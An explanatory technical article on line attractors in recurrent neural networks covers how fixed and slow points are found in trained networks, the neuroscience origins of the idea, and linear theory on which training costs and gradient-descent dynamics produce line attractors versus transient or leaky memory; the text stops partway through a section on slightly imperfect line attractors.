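# Line attractors in recurrent neural networks: the training objectives that create them and what they imply for learned dynamics

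## What a line attractor is and how one is found in a trained network

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple units whose connections form loops, so the units' activity at one moment helps determine their activity at the next. The network's *state* is the list of numbers, one per unit, that it carries from one time step to the next. This lets the network retain information after the input that supplied it has ended. A line attractor is the textbook way to store a quantity that varies continuously, such as a position or a running total. It is a continuous line of states in which the network can rest. Each point on the line represents one value, and activity that strays off the line returns to the line.

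Neuroscientists developed the idea of a line attractor in the 1990s to explain how the brain holds a value in memory. In *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, Khona and Fiete (2022) review the models that grew out of this idea and credit them with explaining persistent working memory and the integration of noisy cues. Researchers who train artificial networks on memory tasks have also found line attractors, or approximate ones, in networks not designed to contain them.

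### The network, the task and the training

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, write the network as a differential equation:

dx/dt = −x + W h(x) + B u + b

The vector x is the state. The term −x is a leak that makes each unit decay to zero in the absence of other input. W holds the weights of the connections between units, and h is a nonlinear function applied to each unit separately, often tanh or the rectifier max(0, x). The external input u enters through its own weights B, and b is a constant input to each unit. F(x) denotes the right-hand side with u = 0, so it is the velocity of the state without external input. Machine-learning networks usually run in discrete steps, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). Simulating the differential equation in small steps of size Δt gives a rule of this form, with f(x) = x + Δt F(x) when the external input is off.

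A typical working-memory task has three phases. First, a cue gives the network a number, say 0.4. During the *delay* that follows, the network receives no input and must remember the number. Finally, it must output 0.4. The training loss is the squared difference between the output and the right answer, averaged over many trials.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, using backpropagation through time. This procedure runs a trial forward, measures the error, and works backwards through the time steps with the chain rule to find how much each weight contributed. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats many thousands of times. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) find that backpropagation through time and its close relatives still train the largest recurrent models, even though the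 models have diversified a great deal.

The loss in this task depends only on the final output and puts no condition on the state during the delay. Sussillo and Barak point out that, in general, supervised training specifies the function but not the mechanism. We therefore have to examine a trained network to find out whether it contains a line attractor.

### Fixed points and their stability

A *fixed point* is a state that the network does not leave when it receives no input, so F(x) = 0 in continuous time and f(x) = x in discrete time. A *slow point*, or approximate fixed point, is a state that the network leaves very slowly.

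The *Jacobian* matrix J determines how a small displacement d from a fixed point grows or shrinks, according to dd/dt = J d. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the velocity of unit i changes as unit j changes. For the network above, that entry is W(i,j) h′(x(j)), with an extra −1 on the diagonal from the leak.

J only stretches or shrinks a displacement along one of its eigenvectors, by a factor equal to the eigenvalue λ, so the displacement changes as e^(λt). With λ = −2 it decays within a couple of time units, and with λ = −0.01 it decays over about a hundred. With a positive λ it grows. Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case displacements rotate and the real part determines whether they grow. At λ = 0 the displacement stays constant, and the fixed point has *marginal stability* in that direction.

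In discrete time the same matrix multiplies a displacement once per step, so the neutral eigenvalue is 1 instead of 0. If the network is simulated in steps of Δt, an eigenvalue λ of the continuous equation becomes 1 + Δt λ. With steps of 0.1, the eigenvalues 0 and −2 become 1 and 0.8.

*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) defines a continuous attractor as a smooth set of fixed points, each marginally stable along the set and stable in all directions that lead away from it. A *line attractor* is the one-dimensional case. A *ring attractor* is a line attractor closed into a circle, which suits it to representing an angle. On an *approximate line attractor*, or slow manifold, the state drifts along the line slowly relative to the length of the task. The *drift speed* is the maximum rate of this drift without input.

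*Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes the larger family these objects belong to. A point attractor is a single stable resting state and can store one item out of a list. A *limit cycle* is a closed loop of states around which the network keeps moving. It can look identical to a ring attractor in a plot, but on a ring attractor the state can stay at rest.

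### A line attractor made of two units

Ságodi and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. It has two units, each of which inhibits the other with weight −1, has no connection to itself and receives a constant push of 1. Here the rectifier acts on the summed input:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

When both activities are below 1, the rectifiers pass their input unchanged, and both equations have the same right-hand side, 1 − x₁ − x₂. Both velocities are zero wherever x₁ + x₂ = 1, so every point on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point.

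The Jacobian on the segment has −1 in all four entries. Its eigenvalue is 0 in the direction (1, −1), which runs along the segment, and −2 in the perpendicular direction (1, 1). The difference x₁ − x₂ and the sum x₁ + x₂ therefore evolve independently. The difference stays constant without input, and the sum's distance from 1 shrinks as e^(−2t).

If the network rests at (0.5, 0.5) and a brief input pulse adds 0.2 to x₁, the state moves to (0.7, 0.5). The sum is now 1.2, which is 0.2 too high, so both activities fall by 0.1 and the state settles at (0.6, 0.4). The difference x₁ − x₂ is now 0.2, the size of the pulse. A second pulse of 0.3 moves the state to (0.9, 0.4), which relaxes to (0.75, 0.25), and the difference becomes 0.5. A third pulse of −0.1 brings the difference to 0.4. The network has added up its inputs, and it will hold the total until something disturbs it. This is called integration,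 in the calculus sense.

The memory in this example has a limited range because the line segment ends at (1, 0). A further positive pulse on unit 1 there raises x₁ above 1, but the rectified output of unit 2 stays at zero and the state slides back to (1, 0), losing the extra input. *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems with multiple time scales and long-range dependencies* (Schmidt, Koppe and colleagues, 2019) points out that a line attractor also accumulates noise along the line together with the real input. The weights must also be exactly right, since almost any small change in them replaces the line of fixed points with a line along which the state drifts slowly.

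### From eye movements to decisions

The idea of a line attractor entered neuroscience through the problem of how the eyes stay still. After the eyes jump to a new angle, the muscles need a constant signal to hold them there, even though the command that moved them has ended. A circuit in the brainstem and cerebellum produces this signal by adding up velocity commands over time to get a position. Seung (1996) proposed in *How the brain keeps the eyes still* that the circuit's persistent activity patterns form an attractive line of fixed points, and that learning could produce such a line by precisely tuning positive feedback.

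A single unit shows why the tuning has to be precise. If its activity decays with a time constant of 0.1 seconds and it excites itself with weight w, the feedback cancels part of the decay and the time constant becomes 0.1/(1 − w) seconds. That is one second at w = 0.9 and twenty seconds at w = 0.995. Memory is perfect only when w is exactly 1, and above 1 the activity grows without limit. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* still describes the eye circuit this way, with feedback that offsets decay and weights that need fine adjustment.

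In a conference paper a year later, Seung warned against taking the ideal literally, using the image of a marble in a trough. If the bottom is perfectly level, the marble stays wherever it comes to rest, but any slight unevenness makes it creep along. Real networks, including trained ones, have uneven troughs. The eye circuit may be further from the ideal than Seung hypothesized. In a later model, from *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, noise causes a systematic drift towards the central eye position, and with strong noise the circuit behaves more like a single fixed point than a line.

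The second landmark study concerns decisions. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaques to judge either the motion or the color of a cloud of moving colored dots, depending on a cue, and to answer with an eye movement. Recordings showed that the irrelevant feature also reached the prefrontal cortex, at a strength that could not explain why it had so little effect on the choice.

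The team then trained a recurrent network on an analogous task. It received noisy motion and color signals plus a context signal, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end of the stimulus. The training did not specify how the network should solve the task. When Mante and colleagues examined the trained network with the sensory inputs off, they found many fixed points arranged in two lines, one for each context. At each point, one eigenvalue was close to zero and the others were strongly negative. The eigenvector for the near-zero eigenvalue pointed to the neighboring fixed point. The two ends of each line were stable fixed points corresponding to the two answers. The network integrated the evidence by moving along the line.

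Its way of ignoring the irrelevant feature was new, and the two-unit network helps to explain it. There, a pulse (p₁, p₂) changes the stored value by p₁ − p₂. A pulse that pushes both units equally leaves no trace, because the relaxation undoes it. So besides the direction of the line there is a second direction, the one against which the network measures an input before storing it. Mante and colleagues call it the selection vector. In the two-unit case the two directions coincide. In their trained network they differed: the line kept much the same direction in both contexts while the selection vector turned, so that it lined up with the relevant input and stood at right angles to the irrelevant one. A motion pulse could push the state a good way along the line in the color context, and the relaxation afterwards would carry it back. (Mathematically, the line is the right eigenvector for eigenvalue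 zero and the selection vector the left one.)

That result is firm for the network but less firm for the monkeys. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted simplified models to prefrontal recordings and found two mechanisms that matched the recordings equally well. One changes the recurrent dynamics with context, as the trained network does, and the other makes subtle changes to the inputs.

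### How to search for fixed and slow points

The fixed points of a two-unit network can be seen in a plot of its dynamics, but finding them in a network with a hundred or a thousand units requires a numerical search. Most later work uses the search method introduced by Sussillo and Barak. Running the network until it settles finds stable fixed points, but it never finds saddles, which attract the state from most directions and repel it along a few, because the state does not stay near them.

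Their procedure treats the search as a minimization in which the weights stay frozen and the state moves.

1. Run the trained network on its task and store the states it passes through. A random subset of these serves as starting points.
2. Define q(x) = ½|F(x)|², half the squared speed of the state. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else.
3. From each starting point, let an optimizer change x so as to lower q. The input stays at zero if the question concerns memory during a delay, or at a constant value if the network normally works under a constant input.
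4. Sort the results. If q falls to the numerical tolerance, the point counts as fixed. If the optimizer gets stuck at a larger value, the point is a local minimum of speed, which Sussillo and Barak call a ghost. To collect slow points, stop the optimizer as soon as q drops below a chosen cutoff.
5. Compute the Jacobian at every point found and read off its eigenvalues.

Step 5 needs justification at a slow point because the state there is already moving. The linear approximation holds for displacements large enough that their effect outweighs this drift and small enough that curvature does not matter. Sussillo and Barak state both conditions as inequalities.

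In the first of two examples, the researchers trained a network of 1,000 units to remember the latest sign of each of three on-off signals, which makes eight possible memories. From 600 starting points, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory, and most of the others were saddles between memories. When the researchers raised the strength of an input pulse in small steps from zero to its normal size, the network's state moved closer to a saddle with each step, until the pulse was strong enough to push it past the saddle to the next memory. Storing separate categories like these doesn't require a line attractor.

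The second network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two input pulses, each a number between −1 and 1, so it had to store two numbers. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, the planar version of an approximate line attractor. At each point, two eigenvalues were near zero and the rest were strongly negative. Only two points on the sheet counted as true fixed points. When the network ran for 1,000 seconds without input, its state drifted visibly over the sheet towards or past them. A trial with a new input took only about 30 seconds, so the drift was too slow to matter for the task.

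### What the search can miss

In the moving-average network, the result depends heavily on the cutoff. With q below 10⁻⁴ there is a sheet, but with the strictest setting there are two isolated points. A reader who saw only the second result would conclude that the network had two memories. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) warns of this mistake and proposes another way to avoid it, which is to run the network without informative input for a limited number of steps and test whether the stored quantity can still be read out. For an agent that had to know its position, the readout began to fail after about 25 steps, by which time the state had moved to fixed points unrelated to the task.

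Points that pass the same cutoff can also move at very different speeds. Since the speed equals √(2q), a point with q = 10⁻¹⁰ takes about 700 time units to move by 0.01, while one with q = 10⁻⁴ takes less than one. Cutoffs from different studies may not be directly comparable either. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts a fixed point when q is below 10⁻¹⁰, but it defines q as the squared change per time step, without the factor of one half. If every unit moved a tenth of the way to its target in each step, q at the same point would be fifty times lower under this definition than under Sussillo and Barak's. A criterion tied to the dynamics is safer, such as the one in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), which admits a slow point only if its residual movement is much smaller than the linear effect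 of a typical displacement.

The results also depend on where the search starts, because q has many local minima and a search finds the ones near its starting point. The sentiment study started from 10,000 states that its networks visited while classifying text. The rhythm study used six starting points per rhythm, all close to the average activity, which is reasonable for finding a few isolated points but could not trace out a line.

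Then there is the risk of seeing a line where there is none. Sussillo and Barak give a two-variable system that has just lost its fixed points:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

When a is slightly above zero, there is no fixed point, but q has a local minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), where the speed is only a/√2. The eigenvalues there are 0 and −2, the same as in the two-unit line attractor. Along the zero-eigenvalue direction, the line attractor's neighboring states are also fixed points, whereas here the speed rises with the square of the distance from the minimum. One near-zero eigenvalue at one point is therefore weak evidence of a line attractor. A convincing case needs a chain of slow points, each with a near-zero-eigenvalue direction that leads to the next, as Mante and colleagues showed. The remaining eigenvalues must also be strongly negative, because some slow points do not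 attract. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) uses "ghost" only for slow points that are stable in every direction across the flow, since only those funnel nearby activity into a narrow channel.

A search for slow points looks only for states where the network's activity nearly stops changing. A network can also store a value in *transient memory*, activity that passes through a sequence of states without settling, or in its position on a limit cycle. In those cases, the search may find nothing or return points that the network never uses.

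### Why training on the answer alone can be difficult

Long delays make a recurrent network harder to train. To learn that an early cue matters for a late answer, backpropagation through time has to carry the error signal back across the whole delay, multiplying it by the Jacobian of each step. If each multiplication shrinks the signal to 0.9 of its size, only about 0.00003 of it remains after 100 steps, so the gradient vanishes and the cue has almost no effect on the weight updates. If each multiplication enlarges it by a factor of 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold over the same delay, so the gradient explodes and the weight updates become erratic. The same product of Jacobians determines how well a trace of the cue survives in the forward direction, so forgetting and vanishing gradients go together. Schmidt and colleagues make this connection exact for networks with rectifier units.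 If such a network settles into a stable fixed point or cycle where its Jacobians shrink every displacement, its gradients cannot explode, however long the trial. A direction with eigenvalue 1 keeps both the memory and the gradient at constant size, so a line attractor helps with learning as well as storage. A network usually has no such direction at the start of training.

An *auxiliary objective* is any term or requirement added to the training loss beyond a correct answer at the end of the trial. Some act on the weights, such as manifold attractor regularization (MAR), a penalty from Schmidt and colleagues that pushes the weights of some units towards perfect storage. Others act on the activity, such as temporal consistency regularization (TCR), which penalizes how much some units change from one time step to the next. Others change the task, for instance by requiring the right output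 throughout the delay or by varying the length of the delay. General penalties on large activity or large weights are not specific to memory, but they can still favor one way of storing a value over another. Some requirements reward activity that keeps changing, which can lead a network to transient memory or a limit cycle instead of a line attractor.

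## Theoretical results on which costs favour a line attractor

A loss on the final answer does not determine how a network remembers, so the mechanism it learns depends on some further preference. A designer may add this preference to the loss, or it may come from how gradient descent updates the weights. For linear networks, the effects of several such preferences can be derived analytically. Qian and Pehlevan (2026) do this in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* for about the smallest task in which the question arises.

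### One number and one delay

Their network is the differential equation of the previous section without the nonlinear function:

dx/dt = −x + W x + b u(t),  y = cᵀx

Here b is the vector of input weights, c is the vector of readout weights, and y is the output. Time is measured in multiples of a single unit's decay time. At time 0 a brief pulse of size z puts the network in the state z b. After a delay τ the output must equal z, and it is unconstrained at all other times.

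The matrix A = W − I combines the recurrent weights with the leak. Multiplying the state by e^(At) advances it by a time t, so the task requires only that cᵀe^(Aτ)b = 1. With c fixed, a network of 100 units has 10,100 free weights to satisfy this one equation.

Qian and Pehlevan compare solutions using two costs. The weight cost is the sum of the squared entries of W and b. The activity cost is the squared length of x, summed over all time from the pulse onwards and averaged over stimuli. They fix the length of c at 1 because otherwise shrinking b and enlarging c could make the activity arbitrarily small.

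### Small weights

Suppose that only the weights cost anything. A simple candidate is W = α c cᵀ, which feeds activity along c back into itself with strength α and does nothing in other directions. Activity along c then decays at rate 1 − α. The input weights should also point along c, and they must be large enough to make up for the decay, so b = e^((1−α)τ) c. The cost is

α² + e^(2(1−α)τ)

Stronger feedback raises the first term and lowers the second. For a delay of 0.5, the cost is lowest at α ≈ 0.685, where it is 1.84, compared with 2.72 with no feedback and 2 at α = 1. The best network for this short delay is therefore leaky, and its memory fades with a time constant of about 3.

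For longer delays (τ ≥ 1), the cost falls all the way to α = 1. Its slope, 2α − 2τe^(2(1−α)τ), is negative for every α below 1. At α = 1 the slope is 2(1 − τ), which is zero when τ = 1 and negative when τ is larger. When α = 1, the feedback cancels the leak. The eigenvalue along c is then 0 and all the others are −1, so the network is a line attractor.

A delay of 1 time constant is very short. Elsewhere in the paper, Qian and Pehlevan model a region of mouse motor cortex during a task with a delay of 1.2 seconds. Their units have a time constant of 40 milliseconds, so that delay lasts 30 time constants.

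The stability requirement, not the weight cost, stops α at 1. For τ = 2 the formula has its minimum near α = 1.14, where the cost is 1.87, compared with 2 at α = 1. In that network the stored value grows during the delay, so the input weights can be smaller. The value also keeps growing after the answer, which makes total activity infinite, so any penalty on activity, however small, rules out this network.

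Strictly, that requirement also excludes α = 1, because a perfect memory never decays and so accumulates infinite activity. The optimal α is therefore below 1, by an amount that depends on κ when the total cost is activity plus κ times the weight cost. With τ = 5 and κ = 100, the best network of the form α c cᵀ has α ≈ 0.978, so its memory fades with a time constant of about 46, or nine delays. For large κ, the gap between α and 1 shrinks roughly as 1/√κ, but at any finite κ the optimum is only an approximate line attractor.

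For delays up to 1, a short calculation shows that no other arrangement of weights has a lower cost. Let q = e^(Aᵀτ)c. The smallest input weights that solve the task are q/|q|², and they add 1/|q|² to the cost. The length of q is at most e^((|W|−1)τ), where |W|² is the sum of the squared recurrent weights. Every network therefore has a cost at least as high as that of the α c cᵀ network with α = |W|.

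For longer delays this bound is too weak, because a stable network can have |W| above 1 and amplify its activity for a while before it dies away. Qian and Pehlevan prove that every stable network still has a cost of at least 2. If |W|² is 2 or more, the recurrent weights alone contribute at least 2 to the cost. If |W| is below 1, the earlier bound suffices. For values in between, they use induction on the size of the network, starting from two units.

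### Low activity

If activity is the only cost, the ranking reverses. A line attractor has the worst possible score because it holds its value forever. Among networks that use a single direction, the best has a decay rate of 1/(2τ) and a total activity of eτ, about 2.7τ, for a pulse of size 1. Networks that use many directions can have far lower total activity, because the signal has to be strong only at readout.

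A feedforward chain does this. Unit N drives unit N − 1, and so on down to unit 1, which the output reads. Every unit decays at rate a, and every link has strength k. If the pulse enters at unit N, the activity of unit 1 follows e^(−at)(kt)^(N−1)/(N−1)!, which peaks at t = (N − 1)/a. Setting a to N/τ puts the peak close to the readout time. If k is much larger than a, each unit is much more active than the one before it, so activity stays weak until the stimulus nears the end of the chain. With the best input weights, the total activity is about πτ/N, so lengthening the chain can make it arbitrarily small.

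No network of N units can solve the task with total activity below τ/N. To prove this, let R be the integral of e^(Aᵀt)e^(At) over all time, so that bᵀRb is the total activity that input weights b cause. The least activity that solves the task is 1/(cᵀM(τ)c), where M(t) = e^(At)R⁻¹e^(Aᵀt). The trace of M, integrated over all time, equals N, and M(t) shrinks as t grows, so its trace at time τ is at most N/τ. Since cᵀM(τ)c cannot exceed the trace, it is also at most N/τ, which gives the bound.

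The chain has a transient memory that an eigenvalue analysis would miss. All its eigenvalues equal −a, which is −5 for 50 units and a delay of 10. This seems to imply that the stimulus is forgotten within one time unit, but the memory survives because activity moves from unit to unit faster than it decays. Other designs also work, such as one Qian and Pehlevan build from oscillations at many frequencies that cancel during the delay and add up at the readout time.

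Such chains need strong connections. The weight term in the objective is roughly N³/τ² for a chain of N units, so any penalty on weights limits the chain's length. Balancing the two terms of the objective gives an optimal length proportional to κ^(−1/4)τ^(3/4), so making the penalty strength κ sixteen times smaller doubles the chain. Qian and Pehlevan stress that these exponents apply to this family of chains, not to recurrent networks in general. The trend itself does not depend on the family. When they minimized the full objective numerically in networks of up to 50 units, the number of independent directions in W rose steadily as the weight penalty decreased.

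The mechanism was hard to see in the activity of those networks, which stayed within a few dimensions because the amplified signal at the end of the chain was much larger than everything else. The directions with weak activity had the most influence on the output, so an analysis of where the activity is largest would miss it.

### Activity against sensitivity to noise

Faint activity has a price of its own. Let s(t) be the vector that says how much the output at time τ changes if a small displacement hits the state at time t. In a linear network s(t) = e^(Aᵀ(τ−t))c. White noise of variance σ² in every unit then adds σ² times the integral of |s|² over the delay to the variance of the answer. Call this integral, extended to an infinite horizon, E_q, and let E_x be the total activity after a pulse of size 1. Qian and Pehlevan show that every solution obeys

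E_x E_q ≥ τ²

The proof starts from the state after a unit pulse, x(t) = e^(At)b. Then s(t)ᵀx(t) = cᵀe^(A(τ−t))e^(At)b = cᵀe^(Aτ)b, which the task sets to 1 throughout the delay, so integrating s(t)ᵀx(t) over the delay gives τ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, τ² is at most the integral of |s|² times the integral of |x|² over the delay. Extending both integrals to infinite time can only increase them, so the bound still holds.

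If the stored signal shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the output has to be at least a hundred times as sensitive to any change in the state, including noise. In the feedforward chain, E_q grows exponentially with the number of units once k exceeds a. A line attractor meets the limit exactly over the delay alone, because x(t) and s(t) both stay equal to c and each integral is τ. Its totals are infinite only because the definitions also include the time after the answer.

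Adding a penalty on noise sensitivity, with coefficient γ, restores steady activity. When the penalty on weights is very small, the optimal networks lie close to the limit and hold their activity at about γ^(1/4) throughout the delay. They are still not line attractors, because their activity spreads over more dimensions as the weight penalty decreases. Persistent activity during a delay is therefore poor evidence of a line attractor unless the weights are also small.

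The result concerns the absolute size of the noise, which is the right measure here because the task fixes the size of the signal. Qian and Pehlevan note from earlier work that amplifying networks can be the best if a network may scale its signal freely and only the signal-to-noise ratio matters.

### How gradient descent builds an integrator

These results describe the solutions with the lowest cost, which training does not necessarily find. Qian and Pehlevan analyse gradient descent on the recall task, starting from small random weights. Early in training, b and c grow towards the average of their starting directions, and W grows along the same direction. From then on, the feedback α and the common length β of the input and readout weights are enough to describe the network. Training keeps them on the curve α = τβ²/2 and stops when the network's output is correct, which happens when β²e^((α−1)τ)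 = 1.

Training ends at α = 1 only when the delay is 2. For shorter delays, α ends below 1 and the memory decays. For longer delays, α ends above 1. At τ = 5 it ends near 1.15, so a network that returns the stored number correctly at time 5 would return more than double that at time 10. To get a line attractor, Qian and Pehlevan cap α at 1 during training. β then rises to 1 and the network reaches the minimum-weight solution. Gradient descent produces the alignment to a single direction, but the marginal stability comes from the cap.

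A task that constrains the response at every moment needs no cap. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, train a linear network on an endless stream of white noise. The target is a running total that forgets at a slow rate r*, so an input t time units ago counts with weight e^(−r*t). From small initial weights the learning again has an alignment phase, whose length grows with the logarithm of 1/σ, where σ is the initial size of the weights. A single eigenvalue of W then separates from the rest. What remains is gradient descent on a loss with two variables, the size u of the input and readout weights and the network's own forgetting rate r:

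L = u⁴/(2r) − 2u²/(r + r*) + 1/(2r*)

The minimum is at u = 1 and r = r*, and it is stable. The trained network has one eigenvalue at −r*, and the others stay close to their initial values. Bordelon and colleagues call this a "detuned line attractor" because activity along its slow direction decays at the target's forgetting rate, r*, instead of persisting.

The equations also explain why training curves often show a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. With u held at 1 and a target that hardly decays, the rate after training time s is (r(0)³ − 9s/2)^(1/3). Starting from r = 1, the network's memory time constant is only 2.2 after nine-tenths of the training it needs, and it passes 10 in the last thousandth. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, find a related effect in nonlinear networks. When a fixed point is about to change its stability,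 the effect of a small weight change accumulates over the whole trial, gradients become very large, and learning concentrates into one or two directions of the state. A network that is forming a slow direction enters this regime by definition. In their trained networks, these episodes coincided with abrupt changes in the loss.

This account depends on small initial weights. If they are large, gradient descent can fit the target while barely changing W, by reading out a suitable mixture of the decay rates that the random network already has. Bordelon and colleagues prove that in very large networks this works if and only if r* lies between 1 − σ and 1 + σ. With σ = 0.9, the slowest available memory has a time constant of 10, so W must change if the task needs a longer one. Below that limit, whether the same task produces a slow direction depends on the starting weights. In principle, the task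 doesn't require a slow direction, because a feedforward chain can approximate the target with an error that falls exponentially with the chain's length.

Older theory bears on whether the learned memory holds up on sequences longer than those in training. *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (2022) proved that, for a target that depends only on the current input, gradient descent in wide linear networks converges to solutions that also work on longer sequences, although other solutions fit the training data equally well. *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (2022) analyzed targets that require memory, for networks with symmetric recurrent weights, and attributed success on longer sequences to the low-dimensional dynamics that training finds. The overshoot at τ = 5 shows that this success is not guaranteed. There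 the loss constrains the response at only one delay, and gradient descent finds a one-dimensional solution that fails at every other delay.

### Learning with internal noise

The theory so far covers networks trained without noise. *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) studies nearly the same integration task with noise added to the state, whose strength can differ between directions. The expected loss then has an extra term for the noise that reaches the output.

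The noise affects which direction becomes slow. During alignment, the components of the input and readout weights along each noise direction grow exponentially, but more slowly where the noise is stronger. Small differences in growth rate soon become large differences in size, so the weights align with the least noisy direction. Without noise, the initial weights alone would determine the slow direction.

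It also changes how well the network remembers. If the input and readout weights stay fixed at size 1, the best forgetting rate for noise of variance σ² is

r = r* √(1+σ²) / (2 − √(1+σ²))

At σ² = 1 the network's best decay rate is 2.4 times the target's, because slower decay would accumulate too much noise. At σ² = 3 the best rate becomes infinite, meaning the network retains no memory.

Networks that can adjust their input and readout weights can reduce the effect of noise by amplifying the input and shrinking the readout. This makes the stored signal large relative to the noise, in line with the trade-off between activity and sensitivity. Training changes the weights in this way, and without a penalty on them it continues to do so indefinitely while r approaches r*. A penalty prevents this. For r* = 1 and a penalty of strength 0.2 on the input and readout weights, noise with a variance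 above about 2.15 makes the silent network optimal, with an output of zero whatever the input. For weak penalties, the threshold is roughly one divided by twice the product of r* and the penalty strength. A mild weight penalty and moderate noise can therefore remove the integrator together, even if neither would alone.

### Why training changes so few dimensions

Nonlinear networks have no such closed equations, but some structure of gradient descent carries over. *KPFlow* (Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) splits the effect of one training step on the network's activity into three stages. The first carries the output errors backwards through the dynamics to find how the state's velocity should change at each moment of each trial. The second, the operator K, converts these desired changes into a weight update and then into the velocity changes that the update actually produces. The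 third, P, carries those velocity changes forward in time to give the change in activity. This change is −P K P* applied to the errors, where P* is the backward stage.

K is the part that restricts how learning can change the velocity, because a change in the recurrent weights acts on the velocity only through the activity those weights multiply. If the activity over all trials fills only a few dimensions, the velocity can change in only a few independent patterns over time and trials, regardless of the errors. For a standard recurrent network, Hazelden and colleagues bound the effective rank of K, the number of patterns that matter, by the dimension of the inputs plus that of the activity.

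They then trained 500 tanh networks to remember a position on a circle across a delay, varying the scale of the initial recurrent weights from 0 to 3. Before training, K had an effective rank of only about 7 even at the largest scale, while the effective rank of P was far higher at every scale. The networks typically ended with a ring of fixed points, whatever the initial scale. Those with larger initial weights learned faster, as the account predicts from their higher-rank K, and their activity remained somewhat higher-dimensional after training.

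This explains well why the learned dynamics are low-dimensional, but less well why they contain fixed points, because a limit cycle also fits in a plane and a narrow K does not rule it out. The rank bound also applies to one training step at a time, and many steps in different directions could add up to a change of higher rank. Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues later derived an exact formula for K in a broad class of models, including transformers, in *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026). The formula shows that current activity limits which errors can change the network, and they present this bias as one mechanism that complements other accounts of simple learned dynamics.

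### What linear theory leaves out

In a linear network without input, the fixed points are either the origin alone or a whole line, plane or larger flat space through it. Such a network cannot have the two-unit segment, a ring attractor, a pair of separate stable states or a stable limit cycle. The linear results can show that small weights favor one slow direction, but not how this preference affects the dynamics of a nonlinear network.

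At τ = 5, for example, the feedback overshoots to α = 1.15 and the linear network's activity grows without bound, which is why the theory needs a cap. A single tanh unit with the same feedback, dx/dt = −x + α tanh(x), stays bounded without one. It has stable resting states at about ±0.68 and an unstable one at zero, so it remembers the sign of its input but loses the size. This memory works very well for a task with two possible stimuli, and Qian and Pehlevan's own nonlinear networks, trained on two stimuli with a strong weight penalty, store them as separate stable fixed points. The same memory would fail for a continuous stimulus, and the linear model cannot predict which outcome training will produce.

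The trade-off between activity and noise also weakens. Its proof relies on the product of sensitivity and state staying at 1 throughout the delay. In a nonlinear network, the sensitivity describes only small displacements around a trajectory, so the product can drift and the exact inequality no longer holds.

Existing theories of learning in nonlinear networks cover restricted cases. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vaidya, 2026) studies a large random tanh network that is initially chaotic and learns to produce a constant output, which feeds back into the network. The chaos stops once the output reaches a critical size that does not depend on the learning rate. Training changes only the readout weights, however, and the network acquires one steady output rather than a range of them.

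Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, come closer to training the recurrent weights themselves. They restrict W to low rank, as in α c cᵀ, and derive equations for learning that are exact for linear networks. For nonlinear networks, the equations hold only in the limit of infinitely many units with Gaussian-distributed weights. In the rank-one linear case, four numbers computed from the weights determine everything the network does, and six more affect only how it learns. Ger and Barak built two networks that shared the first four numbers but differed in the others. Both had the same activity and output, even under input noise, but during training one network's learning plateaued and the other's did not. Two networks with the same line attractor can therefore respond quite differently to the same further training.

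## Theoretical results on slightly imperfect line attractors

Training rarely gives a network the exact weights that a line attractor needs. Even in the linear theory, uncapped gradient descent on the recall task reached them at only one delay. Neuroscientists call this need for exact weights the fine-tuning problem. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) still presents the strong objection that an infinitesimal change in the dynamics can destroy the line, so that the memory rapidly drifts or collapses. Ságodi and colleagues accept that the line of fixed points disappears but argue that the memory degrades slowly.

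### Two units with slightly wrong weights

The two-unit network from the first section shows both sides of the dispute. Let each unit inhibit the other with weight −w instead of −1:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − w x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − w x₁)

While both rectifiers pass their input, the eigenvalue is w − 1 in the direction (1, −1) and −1 − w in the direction (1, 1). The stored value is the difference x₁ − x₂, so it is proportional to e^((w−1)t).

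At w = 0.99 the slow eigenvalue is −0.01. The only fixed point is the center, where both activities are about 0.503, and every stored value decays towards zero with a time constant of 100. A stored difference of 0.4 falls to about 0.15 (0.4/e) after 100 time units.

At w = 1.01 the slow eigenvalue is +0.01 and the center becomes unstable. The difference of 0.4 grows, and after about 90 time units unit 1 is active enough to silence unit 2, and the state settles at (1, 0). Any negative initial difference leads to (0, 1) instead, so in the long run the network retains only the sign of the stored difference.

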